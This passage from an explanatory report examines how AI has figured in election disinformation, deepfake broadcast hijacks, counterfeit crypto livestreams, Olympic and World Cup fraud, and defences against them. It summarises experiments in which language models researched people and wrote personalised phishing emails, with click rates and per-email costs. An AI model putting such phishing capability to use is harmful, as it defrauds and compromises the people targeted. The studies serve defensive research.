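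Tactics have since changed, according to *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026), which draws on threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors. Those reports are the best public evidence on the subject, but they cover only operations that somebody caught, so they are more useful for learning what foreign operators try than for estimating how active those operators are or how many votes they change.

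### Real faults and false explanations

Election day, 3 November 2026, was mostly routine. Fifield and Elkind (2026), in *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*, reported that experts' worst fears had largely not come true. The false claims that spread that day depended little on AI. Ballot scanners did break down in Westchester County, New York, and there were real equipment problems in Florida, but people made up the explanations for them.

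The audience had already heard that explanation from President Donald Trump, who had said repeatedly, without evidence, that fraud was widespread in American elections and that illegal votes were helping Democrats. For someone who already believes this, a photograph of a broken scanner with a caption as short as "they're doing it again" is enough to suggest fraud, without a convincing video of a person tampering with it. Ben Hovland, whom Trump had dismissed from the federal Election Assistance Commission earlier in the year, worried that the months of noise and doubt would also keep some people from voting.

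Around the midterms, Facebook users also made claims in the other direction, saying that voting machines were changing Democratic votes into Republican ones. There is no evidence that anyone set the machines to switch votes. Touchscreens sometimes register the wrong choice at first, because of poor calibration or a voter's mistake, but almost everywhere in the United States voters can check a paper ballot before they cast it, and officials can later compare the paper with the machine count.

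The pictures behind such stories are genuine, so officials can answer the stories only by finding out what went wrong and showing that they still counted the ballots. This work requires engineering and record-keeping, and deepfake detectors can't help with it.

The pattern was similar in 2024. Tuquero found that the most widely shared falsehoods about vote counting, postal ballots and voting machines relied mainly on text posts and on pictures or videos taken out of context. Paul Barrett of New York University concluded that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters".

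### How much can the evidence detect?

Christina Walker, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff built the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database at Purdue University to collect political deepfakes systematically. Satire was the most common purpose among the cases they recorded, followed by damage to someone's reputation and then entertainment, so not every political deepfake is an attempt to fool voters.

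However, the database cannot show how common deepfakes are, and it was not built to measure their effect on votes. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* says it held just under 500 examples going back to 2017, and describes even this collection as far from representative. Several other trackers had found fewer than 100 examples each. Fakes enter such collections when someone recognises and reports them, so a convincing one that circulates only in private chats is likely to be missing.

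Data from social media companies have a similar weakness. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the 2024 elections. That suggests AI was not the main source of falsehoods on its services, but fact-checkers examine only some rumours and can recognise only some of the AI content they examine.

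Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from 2024 and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on election results and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. For example, politicians with large followings can spread a false claim by repeating it in speeches, so they have little need for a synthetic video. This is a reasonable reading of 2024, but the review was published before the sharp growth in AI advertising in 2026.

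The first assessments of the midterms reach a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that the ads had not swayed voters, and quoted Republican strategists who said campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Talarico won his race, and Republicans, who paid for most of the AI-made ads, did badly across the country.

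These results make it unlikely that the ads helped Republicans much, but they do not show that the ads had no effect. Democrats had a strong year for reasons unrelated to AI. Without the ads, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if the ads angered his supporters into voting. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads.

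Such a comparison needs a very large sample. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a fake persuades 2% of the people who see it to abandon a candidate. If the candidate has 50% support among people who did not see the fake, support among those who did will be 48%. A researcher needs about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. An ordinary election poll questions about a thousand people in total, and often only a small fraction of them have seen any particular fake.

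Another problem, besides sample size, is that people who see a fake about a Democrat are more likely to follow Republican accounts, so they would differ from other voters even if the fake had no effect. Researchers can solve this by choosing at random who sees the fake, but deliberately showing real voters a deceptive fake just before an election would be hard to justify. Most experiments therefore use hypothetical choices or measure opinions outside a real election.

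"No visible effect" is a fair description of the known cases. The finding is meaningful because an effect of five or ten percentage points would probably have shown up somewhere, though an effect of a few tenths of a point would not have. An effect that small would matter only in a very close race, but a country that elects thousands of officials on the same day will have some very close races.

### When real evidence is called fake

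The existence of deepfakes can also affect an election by letting candidates dismiss real evidence as fake. In December 2023 Trump claimed that a genuine montage of his own gaffes was AI-generated, and in August 2024 he said the same of a real crowd at a Harris rally. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN linked him to offensive comments on a pornography forum. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be nearly impossible. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he considers such denials a greater danger than people being fooled by a deepfake.

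*The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether such denials work. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician. The researchers then varied the politician's response. In some versions the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in others the politician blamed opponents for spreading false stories, which invites supporters to rally behind the politician. The comparison groups saw an apology or no response.

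Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician and worked better than apologising or staying silent when participants had read about the scandal, but they were largely ineffective against video. The denials did not reduce participants' general trust in the media, which counts against the fear that each such lie makes people more doubtful of everything.

Robinson's case only partly fits the experiments. The evidence against him was written, which a denial should weaken most, yet he still lost by a wide margin. A denial may win back some support but not enough to win an election. The finding on video may also be out of date, because the experiments took place before anyone with a phone could make a convincing fake. Viewers who have since seen the deepfake of Talarico singing in a dress have more reason to believe a politician who says that a genuine video is fake.

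## What have fakes done to broadcasts and sporting events?

The people who released deepfakes before the votes in Slovakia and Argentina had to find an audience, but a broadcaster already has viewers who trust it. Attackers can exploit that trust by breaking into a real channel and taking it over, running a counterfeit channel beside the real one, or posting fake clips elsewhere under the broadcaster's name, which requires little more than a copied logo. Someone posted fake clips this way under the name of RTÉ in Ireland.

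Counterfeit livestreams have caused the clearest measured harm, by taking money from viewers. A few fakes about the Olympics have drawn large audiences, but nobody has shown that they affected the running of the Games.

### Taking over a real channel

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into a news broadcast on the channel Ukraine 24. They changed the scrolling text at the bottom of the screen to show a false message from President Volodymyr Zelensky. The message urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and said Zelensky had fled Kyiv, according to the *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. The same day, a deepfake video appeared online in which Zelensky stood at a lectern and made a similar appeal.

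The deepfake video probably never aired on television. A photo caption in the DFRLab report says it did, but the text says the video appeared only on hacked websites. Digital Watch's *Deepfake of Zelenskyy tells Ukrainian troops to ‘surrender’* likewise describes a false message on the live ticker and a video that appeared briefly on the station's website.

Zelensky immediately recorded a reply. Petrenko (2022), in *"Zelenskyy surrender" statement appears on live TV, President reacts*, reported the reply at 12:59 that day, so the correction took hours at most. Ukrainians also had reason to be suspicious, because a public notice had warned them to expect deepfakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Purported Deepfake of Ukrainian President Zelensky Aired on Television Station Website* (2022).

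John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, which researches digital threats, told Fortune (2022) that the fake video of Zelensky was unconvincing and that Zelensky could reply quickly. Because the fake was so crude, we can't tell from this case whether a quick reply would work against a convincing fake. Even here, some commenters in Russia doubted the denial and suggested that Zelensky had posted the video himself in desperation and then changed his mind.

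A more elaborate takeover interrupted television in the United Arab Emirates at about 10:30 p.m. on 10 December 2023. Khaleej Times' *UAE* (2023) reported that people watching European channels saw the message "We have no choice but to hack to deliver this message to you." An AI-generated newsreader then presented a bulletin about Palestinian women and children in Israeli prisons, with distressing pictures. The problem was still unresolved the next day.

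Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* attributed the attack to Cotton Sandstorm, a group belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Viewers in Canada and Britain reported similar interruptions, including to BBC programmes, but Adweek noted that the hackers had not broken into the BBC directly. Dark Reading's *Hacktivists Interrupt UAE TV Streams With a Message About Gaza* (2023) suggested that the weak point was a questionable company supplying programmes to set-top boxes. A broadcaster can therefore lose control of what some viewers see even if its own studio is secure.

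Nobody has published how many people saw the bulletin. The claim that the hackers entered three streaming services comes from their own videos. Viewers' reports support the basic story, but Iranian groups exaggerated other attacks during the same war. One claimed to have taken control of security cameras at Israel's Nevatim air base, but Microsoft traced its footage to a town with a street called Nevatim.

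The hackers used an AI newsreader, so they did not need to hire a presenter. But the newsreader did not deceive viewers about who was speaking, because the opening message announced the hack. The hackers at Ukraine 24 came closer to passing off a false message as real news, although they probably used only text on air.

### Counterfeit livestreams

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, gave a keynote speech in Washington on 28 October 2025, at a time Nvidia had advertised in advance. While he spoke, a YouTube channel called NVIDIA Live showed a deepfake of him promoting a cryptocurrency scam. The fake Huang said he was briefly postponing the main talk to announce a "crypto mass adoption event", which gave people who had come for the speech a reason to keep watching. A QR code on the screen led to instructions for sending money.

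A fake livestream of Nvidia's GTC event used a deepfake of Jensen Huang to promote a crypto scam. At one point it showed 95,000 viewers while the real stream showed 12,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fake Nvidia GTC stream hosting deepfake Jensen Huang crypto scam* (2025). The fake was also YouTube's top result for people who searched for the event by name. Engadget's *More people watched a fake NVIDIA livestream than the real thing* reported peaks of about 100,000 viewers for the fake and 20,000 for the real one. Martindale (2025) reported in *Deepfake videos of NVIDIA CEO and fictional SNAP recipients* that the fake stayed online for nearly an hour.

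These figures probably exaggerate how many people the fake reached. The 95,000 and 12,000 come from posts by one journalist, Dylan Martin of the trade publication CRN, who spotted the stream. According to TechSpot, some of the fake stream's viewers were probably bots. The count for the real stream may leave out people who watched it on Nvidia's own website.

Fraudsters have run similar streams during Apple's product presentations and SpaceX's rocket launches. A fake Tesla event on 18 June 2024 is unusually well documented because researchers watched it as it happened. DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024) describes how someone turned a gaming channel with 420,000 subscribers into a copy of Tesla's. The channel kept its verification badge under its new name. It then looped a 200-second deepfake of Elon Musk promising to double any cryptocurrency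 viewers sent.

The researchers recorded the viewer count every minute. It reached 81,000, but as many as 20,000 viewers seemed to arrive or leave at once, so the researchers suspected that much of the audience was fake. The payments were easier to verify because cryptocurrency transactions are public. The scammers' accounts received $50,537.

A user warned the channel's owner about the Tesla stream at 2:22 p.m., but it continued until 9:33 p.m. YouTube was still recommending it at about 6 p.m., which is how a DFRLab researcher found it. Viewers could not warn one another in the comments, because the scammers had turned them off. DFRLab could not establish whether hackers had stolen the channel or its owner had lent it to them.

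Few viewers of such streams pay, but some of those who do lose a lot. In *Give and Take*, Liu, Kappos and colleagues (2024) searched YouTube over 26 weeks from July 2023 for cryptocurrency giveaway scams and found 2,069 scam livestreams on 1,632 channels. They identified 399 apparent victims, or about 4 for every 100,000 views, by matching the streams with payments made during them or up to eight hours afterwards. The payments totalled $1.9 million, and 20 of them made up half of that amount.

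At that rate, 95,000 views would produce about four victims, who would lose some $18,000 in total. This estimate is rough for the fake Nvidia stream because more people may have watched it overall than at its peak, and it is unclear whether anyone paid. But it shows why a scammer would want a large audience even if nearly everyone recognises the fraud, and a well-known event draws one at a scheduled time.

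Liu and colleagues also found that cryptocurrency exchanges, companies that hold and trade the currency for their customers, may be able to limit the losses. Exchanges sent 58% of the payments to the YouTube scams and similar ones on Twitter, and they can warn a customer who is about to make a large transfer or block payments to a known scam account. This could protect people even when YouTube is slow to remove a stream, provided someone identifies the scammers' accounts in time.

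### Fake news reports about the Olympics

*Olympics Has Fallen* was a feature-length bogus documentary narrated in a fake Tom Cruise voice. Russian-linked accounts began promoting it in the summer of 2023, a year before the Paris Games, to discredit the leaders of the International Olympic Committee (IOC). Microsoft's *How Russia is trying to disrupt the 2024 Paris Olympic Games* (2024) describes how the film's makers copied Netflix's opening sequence and invented five-star reviews from the *New York Times* and the BBC. They also paid American celebrities for personal video greetings, which they edited to look like endorsements.

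The film took more effort than most propaganda, but no audience figures are public. It also had obvious faults. Gizmodo noticed that the narrator repeated a line for no reason and that the sound briefly cut out.

The film probably got much of its attention from press coverage. A year after its release, and two days before the opening ceremony in Paris, a journalist asked IOC spokesman Mark Adams about it at a press conference. "Clearly there is a campaign of some sort going on," he replied, according to The Moscow Times (2024). His answer put the film back in the news just as public attention was turning to the Games.

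Microsoft calls the group behind the film Storm-1679, and other researchers call it Matryoshka or Operation Overload. The group mostly made short clips that imitated news reports. One used Euronews branding to claim that Parisians were buying property insurance because they feared terrorism. Another imitated France 24 and said buyers had returned 24% of Olympic tickets.

VIGINUM found that people who debunked certain fakes helped to spread them, giving them visibility they would probably not have gained otherwise. Matryoshka's operators sent their own fakes to fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, seemingly to exploit this effect. VIGINUM therefore advises weighing how likely a fake is to spread beyond its first audience before exposing it publicly. But it also acknowledges that the strong response from journalists and officials may be one reason most of the fakes about Paris did not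 spread far.

The same group ran a smaller campaign against the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina d'Ampezzo in February 2026. *Fake Euronews videos used in large Milan Cortina Olympics disinformation campaign* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Antibot4Navalny, a collective that studies Russian bot networks, counted about 60 posts linked to the Games, compared with 190 for Paris. For the Winter Games, the collective also counted at least 35 videos that impersonated news outlets, research bodies or government organisations.

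Most of these fakes were about Ukrainians. The one with the largest known audience was an altered report from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, claiming that organisers had housed Ukrainian athletes apart from everyone else because of bad behaviour in Paris. *False narratives and AI-generated images go viral amid 2026 Winter Olympics* (2026), from the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, explains that the first 16 seconds were genuine and the rest was AI-generated. CBC's fact-checkers showed this by comparing the clip with the original, which was still on CBC's TikTok account.

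The altered CBC report had more than a million views before CBC confirmed that it was fake, so keeping quiet about it would not have kept it obscure. A fake Euronews report claiming that Ukrainian refugees had robbed a Euronews crew had more than 114,000 views on X.

The campaign also used real news from the Games. After officials disqualified the Ukrainian skeleton racer Vladyslav Heraskevych over a helmet that honoured athletes killed in the war, a fake Euronews report claimed that Ukrainian fans had vandalised Milan in response. Someone altered a photograph of a Hungarian skier to put an anti-Ukrainian slogan on his glove. Graphika's *Slippery Slopes* (2026) found a fabricated news clip in which a former IOC president proposed banning all Ukrainian athletes who used the Games for publicity.

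Some false stories did about as well without AI. One post used a real photograph of the Swedish skier Frida Karlsson and described her as a Swedish princess who had insulted President Trump. It had more than 77,000 views, nearly as many as the fake report about the Euronews crew.

Researchers found much less covert activity before the 2026 World Cup. Recorded Future's *Threats to the 2026 FIFA World Cup* (2026), published a week before the first match, found no distinct covert Russian campaign against the tournament. Russia, China and Iran were spreading their messages mainly in the open, through state media and diplomats. Recorded Future suggested that Russian groups had less reason to target the event because Ukraine had not qualified. The groups were also busy with an election in Armenia and preparations for the US midterms.

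But we can learn little from that assessment about what happened during the tournament. The most widely viewed fake at the Winter Olympics appeared after the Games had begun, and nobody could have predicted the disqualification that inspired several other fakes.

### Protecting a live production

Several parties handle a live programme before it reaches viewers, and false material can enter at each stage. The hackers who attacked Ukraine 24 gained access to its on-screen text, while those who interrupted viewing in the Emirates seem to have broken in after the programmes left the broadcasters. The table lists the main places to protect.

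| Stage | What could go wrong | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures travel from the venue to the studio | Someone substitutes another feed | Authenticate the signal and keep a second feed on a separate route |
| The studio adds text, graphics and recorded clips | An intruder inserts a false message | Restrict accounts and keep a quick way to remove all graphics |
| Cable, satellite and streaming companies deliver the programme | Someone replaces it on the way to viewers | Authenticate the signal at each handover and monitor what viewers receive |
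| The broadcaster posts on its website and social media | An intruder publishes a false statement or stream | Protect logins and agree an emergency contact at each platform |

Most of these safeguards depend on controlling accounts. Staff should each have their own login, protected by a password and a physical security key, and only a few people should be able to rename a channel or start a stream. Organisers can close unused accounts and test the rest weeks before the event. Platforms have to help too. The fake Tesla channel would have been less convincing if YouTube had removed its verification badge as soon as the name changed.

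Organisers cannot shut down a counterfeit stream with their own logins, because it runs on someone else's account. But they can publish the official link well in advance and open the real stream early with a countdown, so that people who search for the event find it first. They can also give the platform the official link before the day and ask staff to search for copies during the event, since a fake that takes an hour to remove can run for the whole of an hour-long speech.

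Signal authentication protects the feed between one company and the next. The sender adds a digital signature that only it can produce, and the receiver's equipment rejects any feed without a valid one. This stops someone from substituting another feed along the way, but it does not verify that the content is true. If an intruder has already changed the ticker inside the studio, the equipment will sign the false text. Provenance data has the same limitation. Authentication also protects viewers only if the last company in the chain checks the signature, and a disreputable set-top box service may not.

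A short delay gives staff time to cut a false picture before it reaches viewers. If a producer needs four seconds to notice a problem and two more to act, the delay must be at least six seconds. It works only if someone is watching the undelayed feed, and it cannot stop material that enters the broadcast after the delay is applied. Sports audiences also dislike long delays, because they may learn of a goal from their phones before they see it.

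A delay also lets a broadcaster suppress true messages. Two days before the attack on Ukraine 24, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's state-controlled Channel One, held up an anti-war poster behind a newsreader during a live broadcast. With a delay and an alert producer, the channel could have kept her off the air.

Staff need a second channel to confirm a surprising message, such as a surrender, an evacuation or the cancellation of a match. Before broadcasting it, a producer should ring a named person on a number agreed in advance, rather than one supplied with the message. The second channel must not share passwords or systems with the first. The hackers who attacked Ukraine 24 had reached both the ticker and a news website, so a viewer who checked one against the other would have found the same false message on both. Zelensky replied through his own Telegram account.

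None of this prevents people from copying a broadcaster's logo and a reporter's voice, as the makers of the CBC fake did without needing access to CBC's systems. But a broadcaster can keep its original reports easy to find, so that anyone who doubts a clip can compare it with the original.

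## How does AI change phishing and fraud timed to an event?

Fraudsters copy the logos of event organisers and election offices, usually to steal passwords or money. An approaching event gives them a believable reason to contact people. AI lets them tailor each message to its recipient for a few cents, and field experiments suggest that tailored messages get more clicks. There is much less evidence that AI drove the fraud around the 2026 World Cup. The largest documented scheme relied on copied websites and paid advertisements.

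### Why a known date helps

Just before an event, many people are waiting for emails that would seem odd in an ordinary month, such as one about match tickets or a new polling place. IT-Online (2026), reporting research by the security vendor Fortinet, describes fans searching for tickets, travel and jobs while organisers are busy with staffing and suppliers.

Experiments suggest that people are more likely to click on phishing emails that are relevant to them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 study by Goel, Williams and Dincelli in which 7,225 students received imitation phishing emails. A message about a threat to their course registration got clicks from 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% for all the messages. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, Bethany and colleagues (2024) tested 9,129 university employees. About 8.4% of those sent an email about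 reserving glasses for a coming solar eclipse clicked, compared with 4.7% for a job offer and 21.5% for an email that seemed to come from the recipient's supervisor.

Urgency seems to matter less than trust in the sender. Bethany and colleagues asked 34 people who had entered data on the fake page what had influenced their decision. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the influence of the internal email address at 4.8 and urgency at 3.4. People may not know why they clicked, but a 2018 study of about 62,000 British public-sector employees also found that urgency increased clicks and authority increased them more.

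A known date also gives fraudsters time to prepare, whereas they have to hurry after an unplanned event. Splunk's *Predicting Cyber Fraud Through Real-World Events* found a surge of newly registered web domains within hours of the first evacuation alerts for the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in January 2025. By contrast, the security vendor Group-IB traced fake World Cup domains to August 2025, ten months before the first match.

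### How many World Cup websites were fake?

Several organisations counted domains, or web addresses, connected with the World Cup or its organiser, FIFA. SecureWorld's *FIFA World Cup 2026 Is a Cybercriminal's Dream Scenario* (2026) reports Fortinet's count, and Intel 471's *FIFA 2026 World Cup* (2026) gives another vendor's. The FBI's *Threat Actors Spoofing FIFA Websites in Advance of the 2026 World Cup* (2026) lists a few examples.

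| Source | What it counted | Total | How many were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortinet | New FIFA-themed domains, January to May 2026 | More than 13,000 | About 1,145 (8.8%) malicious or suspicious |
| Intel 471 | "fifa"-themed domains created since January 2026 | About 19,000 | No share given |
| Group-IB | Domains imitating FIFA's sites, registered since August 2025 | More than 4,300 | More than 300 confirmed active, 140 suspicious, about 3,800 unused |
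| FBI | Examples of domains posing as FIFA's | 36 | All 36, according to the FBI |

These totals overlap, so they cannot be added together. They differ because each organisation searched for different things over a different period. A search for domain names containing "fifa" finds harmless fan sites as well as fakes, and it misses five of the FBI's 36 examples, including worldcup26ticket.com. Cyber Daily's *Kick off! Cyber criminals are exploiting FIFA World Cup 2026 fever* (2026) notes that many of Fortinet's 13,000 domains were legitimate.

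The evidence therefore supports hundreds of confirmed fakes and perhaps a thousand or more suspicious domains, rather than 13,000 or 19,000 fraudulent sites. Even Fortinet's figure of 1,145 is based partly on patterns in the domain names. Group-IB calls all 4,300 of its domains fraudulent, although most were not yet in use. Unused domains are worth watching because their owners can activate them quickly, but no one has yet been cheated through them. Every figure in the table except the FBI's comes from a company that sells protection against such sites.

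The large number of domains is also weak evidence that AI was involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Thousands of Fake FIFA Domains Target World Cup Fans* (2026) reports that Group-IB flagged a comparable surge before the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, which began before ChatGPT was released.

### The cloned ticket sites

Group-IB linked more than 300 phishing domains to one Chinese-speaking operator, which it named GHOST STADIUM. Many victims arrived through Facebook advertisements that offered tickets for as little as $60 and used countdown timers to rush buyers. The fake site closely copied FIFA's website, including its login page, in 11 languages. When a fan entered a password, the site recorded it and redirected the fan to the real FIFA site, so nothing seemed wrong. The operator could then lock the fan out of the account and resell any tickets in it. Other visitors paid for tickets they never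 received.

Such a site requires little original writing because the operators can copy FIFA's text. A second analysis of the network, *Chinese-speaking Operators Clone FIFA's World Cup 2026 Ticketing Site* (2026), calls its technical sophistication "very limited". The operators copied the entire official site and put the same copy on hundreds of cheap domains.

Group-IB estimated losses of $71 million to $474 million from fake premium tickets alone, but it extrapolated this range from one site rather than adding up losses that victims reported. Its researchers saw more than 600 people register on that site, assumed the same number for each of the 79 sites selling premium tickets, and multiplied the resulting 47,400 victims by ticket prices of $1,500 to $10,000. The calculation also assumes that everyone who registered paid. If only one in twenty did, the same method would give $3.6 million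 to $24 million. Group-IB's suggestion that the whole campaign could have cost billions is even more speculative.

Recorded Future found 33 domains for fake World Cup-themed shops, linked to 2,500 online advertisements in April and May 2026. It forecast that AI-generated content would probably push fraud above the level of earlier World Cups.

Some of the fakes targeted workers. Six of the FBI's 36 examples had job-related names such as fifa-hiring.com. Fortinet also found calendar invitations that offered fake jobs in the name of FIFA or sponsors such as Coca-Cola and led to a fake Google login page. *Cyber Intel Deep Dive* (Miller-Osborn and Miller, 2026) identified at least 27 domains that imitated the IT tools FIFA's own employees use. An employee's stolen password may let an intruder into the organiser's systems, a more serious risk than the loss of a fan's ticket.

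### Voters, campaigns and election offices

The figures for election-themed domains are harder to interpret because nobody has published what share of them is malicious. In January 2026, the security vendor Check Point (2026) counted about 1,300 newly registered domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote". Without a figure for an ordinary month, readers cannot tell from these counts whether January was unusual. Between 13 April and 14 May, the count for "vote" was about 4,010, 36% more than in January, while the count for "election" fell to about 1,140.

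PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) presented the registrations as a possible warning sign. Check Point itself acknowledges that a registration does not prove malicious intent. Candidates and civic groups also register such names as primaries approach, and a simple search for "vote" would also match domain names containing "devoted".

The evidence of attempts to deceive campaign staff is firmer. In 2024 the Iranian state group APT42 targeted people connected with both the Trump and Biden campaigns. Many of the attempts failed, but according to Recorded Future the group got into at least one senior consultant's Gmail account. Someone using the name "Robert" later sent journalists a document from the Trump campaign.

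Fraudsters can also buy passwords that other criminals have stolen. By May 2026 Check Point had found about 9,500 leaked logins for ActBlue, which handles donations to Democrats, and 6,500 for its Republican counterpart, WinRed. A criminal could use them to take over donors' accounts or write donors more believable messages. Check Point expected fake domains to support phishing against election officials too, but its domain counts do not show that this happened.

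### What AI adds in controlled tests

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, told them to expect marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails with some human help.

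Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 75%, and the study could have missed a large difference between the AI and the experts. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, published in a journal in June 2026, is the same study with the same participants and click rates, not a replication.

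A much larger field experiment found a clear advantage for the human writer. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their software searched the web for each address and wrote a personal message with AI models running on the researchers' own computers. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails, spending seven minutes on each.

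| Study | Type of email | Clicks, AI-written | Clicks, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Personalised by AI, or written by experts for the group | 54% | 54% |
| Bethany and colleagues | Timed to an eclipse | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| Bethany and colleagues | From a supervisor | 21.3% | 21.7% |
| Bethany and colleagues | Job offer | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic | 3.7% | 4.1% |
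| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The eclipse email is the closest of these to fraud timed to an event, and the AI version did better than the human one. But Bethany and colleagues compared only one AI email with one human email on each topic, so the result may reflect those two texts rather than a general advantage for AI.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation nearly tripled the click rate. Part of that difference arises because only people with information about them online could get a personalised email, while most recipients of generic emails had none. Among the 600 people who had such information online but got a generic email, about 7% clicked on the AI version and 5% on the human one. The click rate for AI-personalised emails was still roughly one and a half times that of the generic AI email and double that of the generic human one.

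More personal information did not always make the AI's emails more effective. People with the longest online profiles clicked on about 6% of the personalised emails, half the rate for people with shorter profiles. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Engineered Persuasion*. They showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of personal detail. With each extra level, the odds that participants said they would click rose by 28%, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers are better evidence of what seems convincing than of what people do in a busy inbox.

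AI's clearest advantage is cost. Czybik and colleagues paid about three cents for each personalised email. The human writer took almost 12 hours to write 100 emails, which got 24 clicks, while the AI system wrote more than 3,300, which got 330. A fraudster who wants to reach every volunteer at a tournament can therefore accept a lower success rate per message. These experiments used AI models well behind those of late 2026, so the human writer's lead in success rate may have narrowed.

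None of this measures how much fraud AI has caused. The two university field studies let their emails bypass spam filters, which a real attacker would have to get through. Clicks also don't measure losses, since only 463 of the 1,052 people who clicked in Bethany and colleagues' experiment went on to enter data. Fake websites were central to the World Cup ticket fraud, but *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out that most research has tested messages instead. An executive at Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, told SecureWorld that AI-assisted phishing had grown explosively since late 2025. That may be true, but the observation doesn't measure AI's effect.

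### Defences that work against well-written messages

Staff can no longer rely on spelling mistakes to reveal a fake. Training may still help with familiar scams. At the German university, clicks on generic emails fell from 5–7% in 2024 to about 4% in the experiment, though absent staff may explain some of the drop. One person in ten still clicked on the personalised emails, even after a warning that a phishing exercise was coming.

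A hardware login key is a small device that a person connects to a computer or phone when logging in. It works only with the web address where its owner registered it, so it protects even an employee who is completely fooled by a fake login page. The key will not produce a login that the attacker can use on the real site. Fortinet recommends phishing-resistant logins of this kind for every vendor, volunteer and partner. Organisers need to hand out keys and spares weeks before the event, because an employee who loses their only key on the day will be locked out.

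A key does not protect a fan who types a card number into a fake shop, or stop malware that steals an open login session. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where Czybik works, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will compromise some accounts and to limit the damage. For example, an organiser can give a temporary ticketing assistant no access to payroll or the main website.

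The FBI advised fans to type fifa.com themselves or use a bookmark, and to avoid sponsored search results. This is safer than inspecting a link, because fake addresses can look genuine. Of the 36 examples the FBI listed, 15 end in ".com" and one begins with "wvvw", which is easy to misread as "www". The FBI also suggested looking for poor graphics, but that would not have exposed the cloned ticket sites, which displayed images from FIFA's own servers.

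For this advice to work, organisers must choose one address early, print it on tickets and official letters, and keep using and paying for it. Cloudflare's *With 14 days to go, we haven’t nailed the basics* (2020) listed local government domains, including hardeecountyelections.com, whose registrations were due to expire within two months of that year's US election. Anyone who took over a lapsed domain could have written to voters as the election office.

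Organisations can protect their email addresses with DMARC, a setting that tells other mail systems what to do with messages that forge their domain, and they should set it to reject those messages. A security executive quoted by SecureWorld said more than a third of FIFA's sponsors and suppliers had no DMARC record. Even a strict setting does not stop a fraudster from sending email from a similar domain.

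Broadcasters can check a surprising message by calling a number agreed in advance. The same check suits requests to change a supplier's bank details, give out a password or announce a new polling place. An incoming call should not count as confirmation, because AI can imitate a voice. Requests from senior people need checking too, since the email in a supervisor's name got the most clicks in Bethany and colleagues' experiment. In a real attack on their university, intruders had taken over seven accounts and tried to divert payments overseas. A call to the real payee could stop such a transfer even if the intruders control the email account. Organisers should list a second contact for each supplier, because the first may be unreachable on a plane or in a stadium.

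Organisers can ask domain registrars and hosting companies to remove a fake site. Check Point, by its own figures, got fake sites removed in 99% of its cases in 2026 and took 12 hours on average. That is too slow for a false polling-place site that appears on election morning, so organisers should start looking for lookalike domains months ahead.

Removing domains one at a time is also a poor way to stop an operator who has hundreds. Payment and advertising accounts are harder to replace. Recorded Future found several fake shops using the same merchant accounts, and Group-IB found shared Facebook advertising identifiers across the cloned ticket sites. If a bank or Facebook closes those accounts, it can cut off many sites at once, including some that nobody has reported. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals create 19,000 FIFA-themed domains ahead of 2026 World Cup* (2026) reports that Visa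 and Meta, which owns Facebook, worked together to disrupt a network that used World Cup branding to lead people to fraudulent gambling sites.

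## Have AI-assisted cyberattacks disrupted an election or a major event?

There is no public evidence that an AI-assisted cyberattack has disrupted a vote, a ceremony or a competition. But most of the events on record took place before September 2026, when AI-assisted attacks began to increase markedly. In February 2018, hackers used stolen staff logins to shut down much of the Winter Olympics' computer network during the opening ceremony, and no later cyberattack on a major event has done as much visible damage.

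### PyeongChang, 2018

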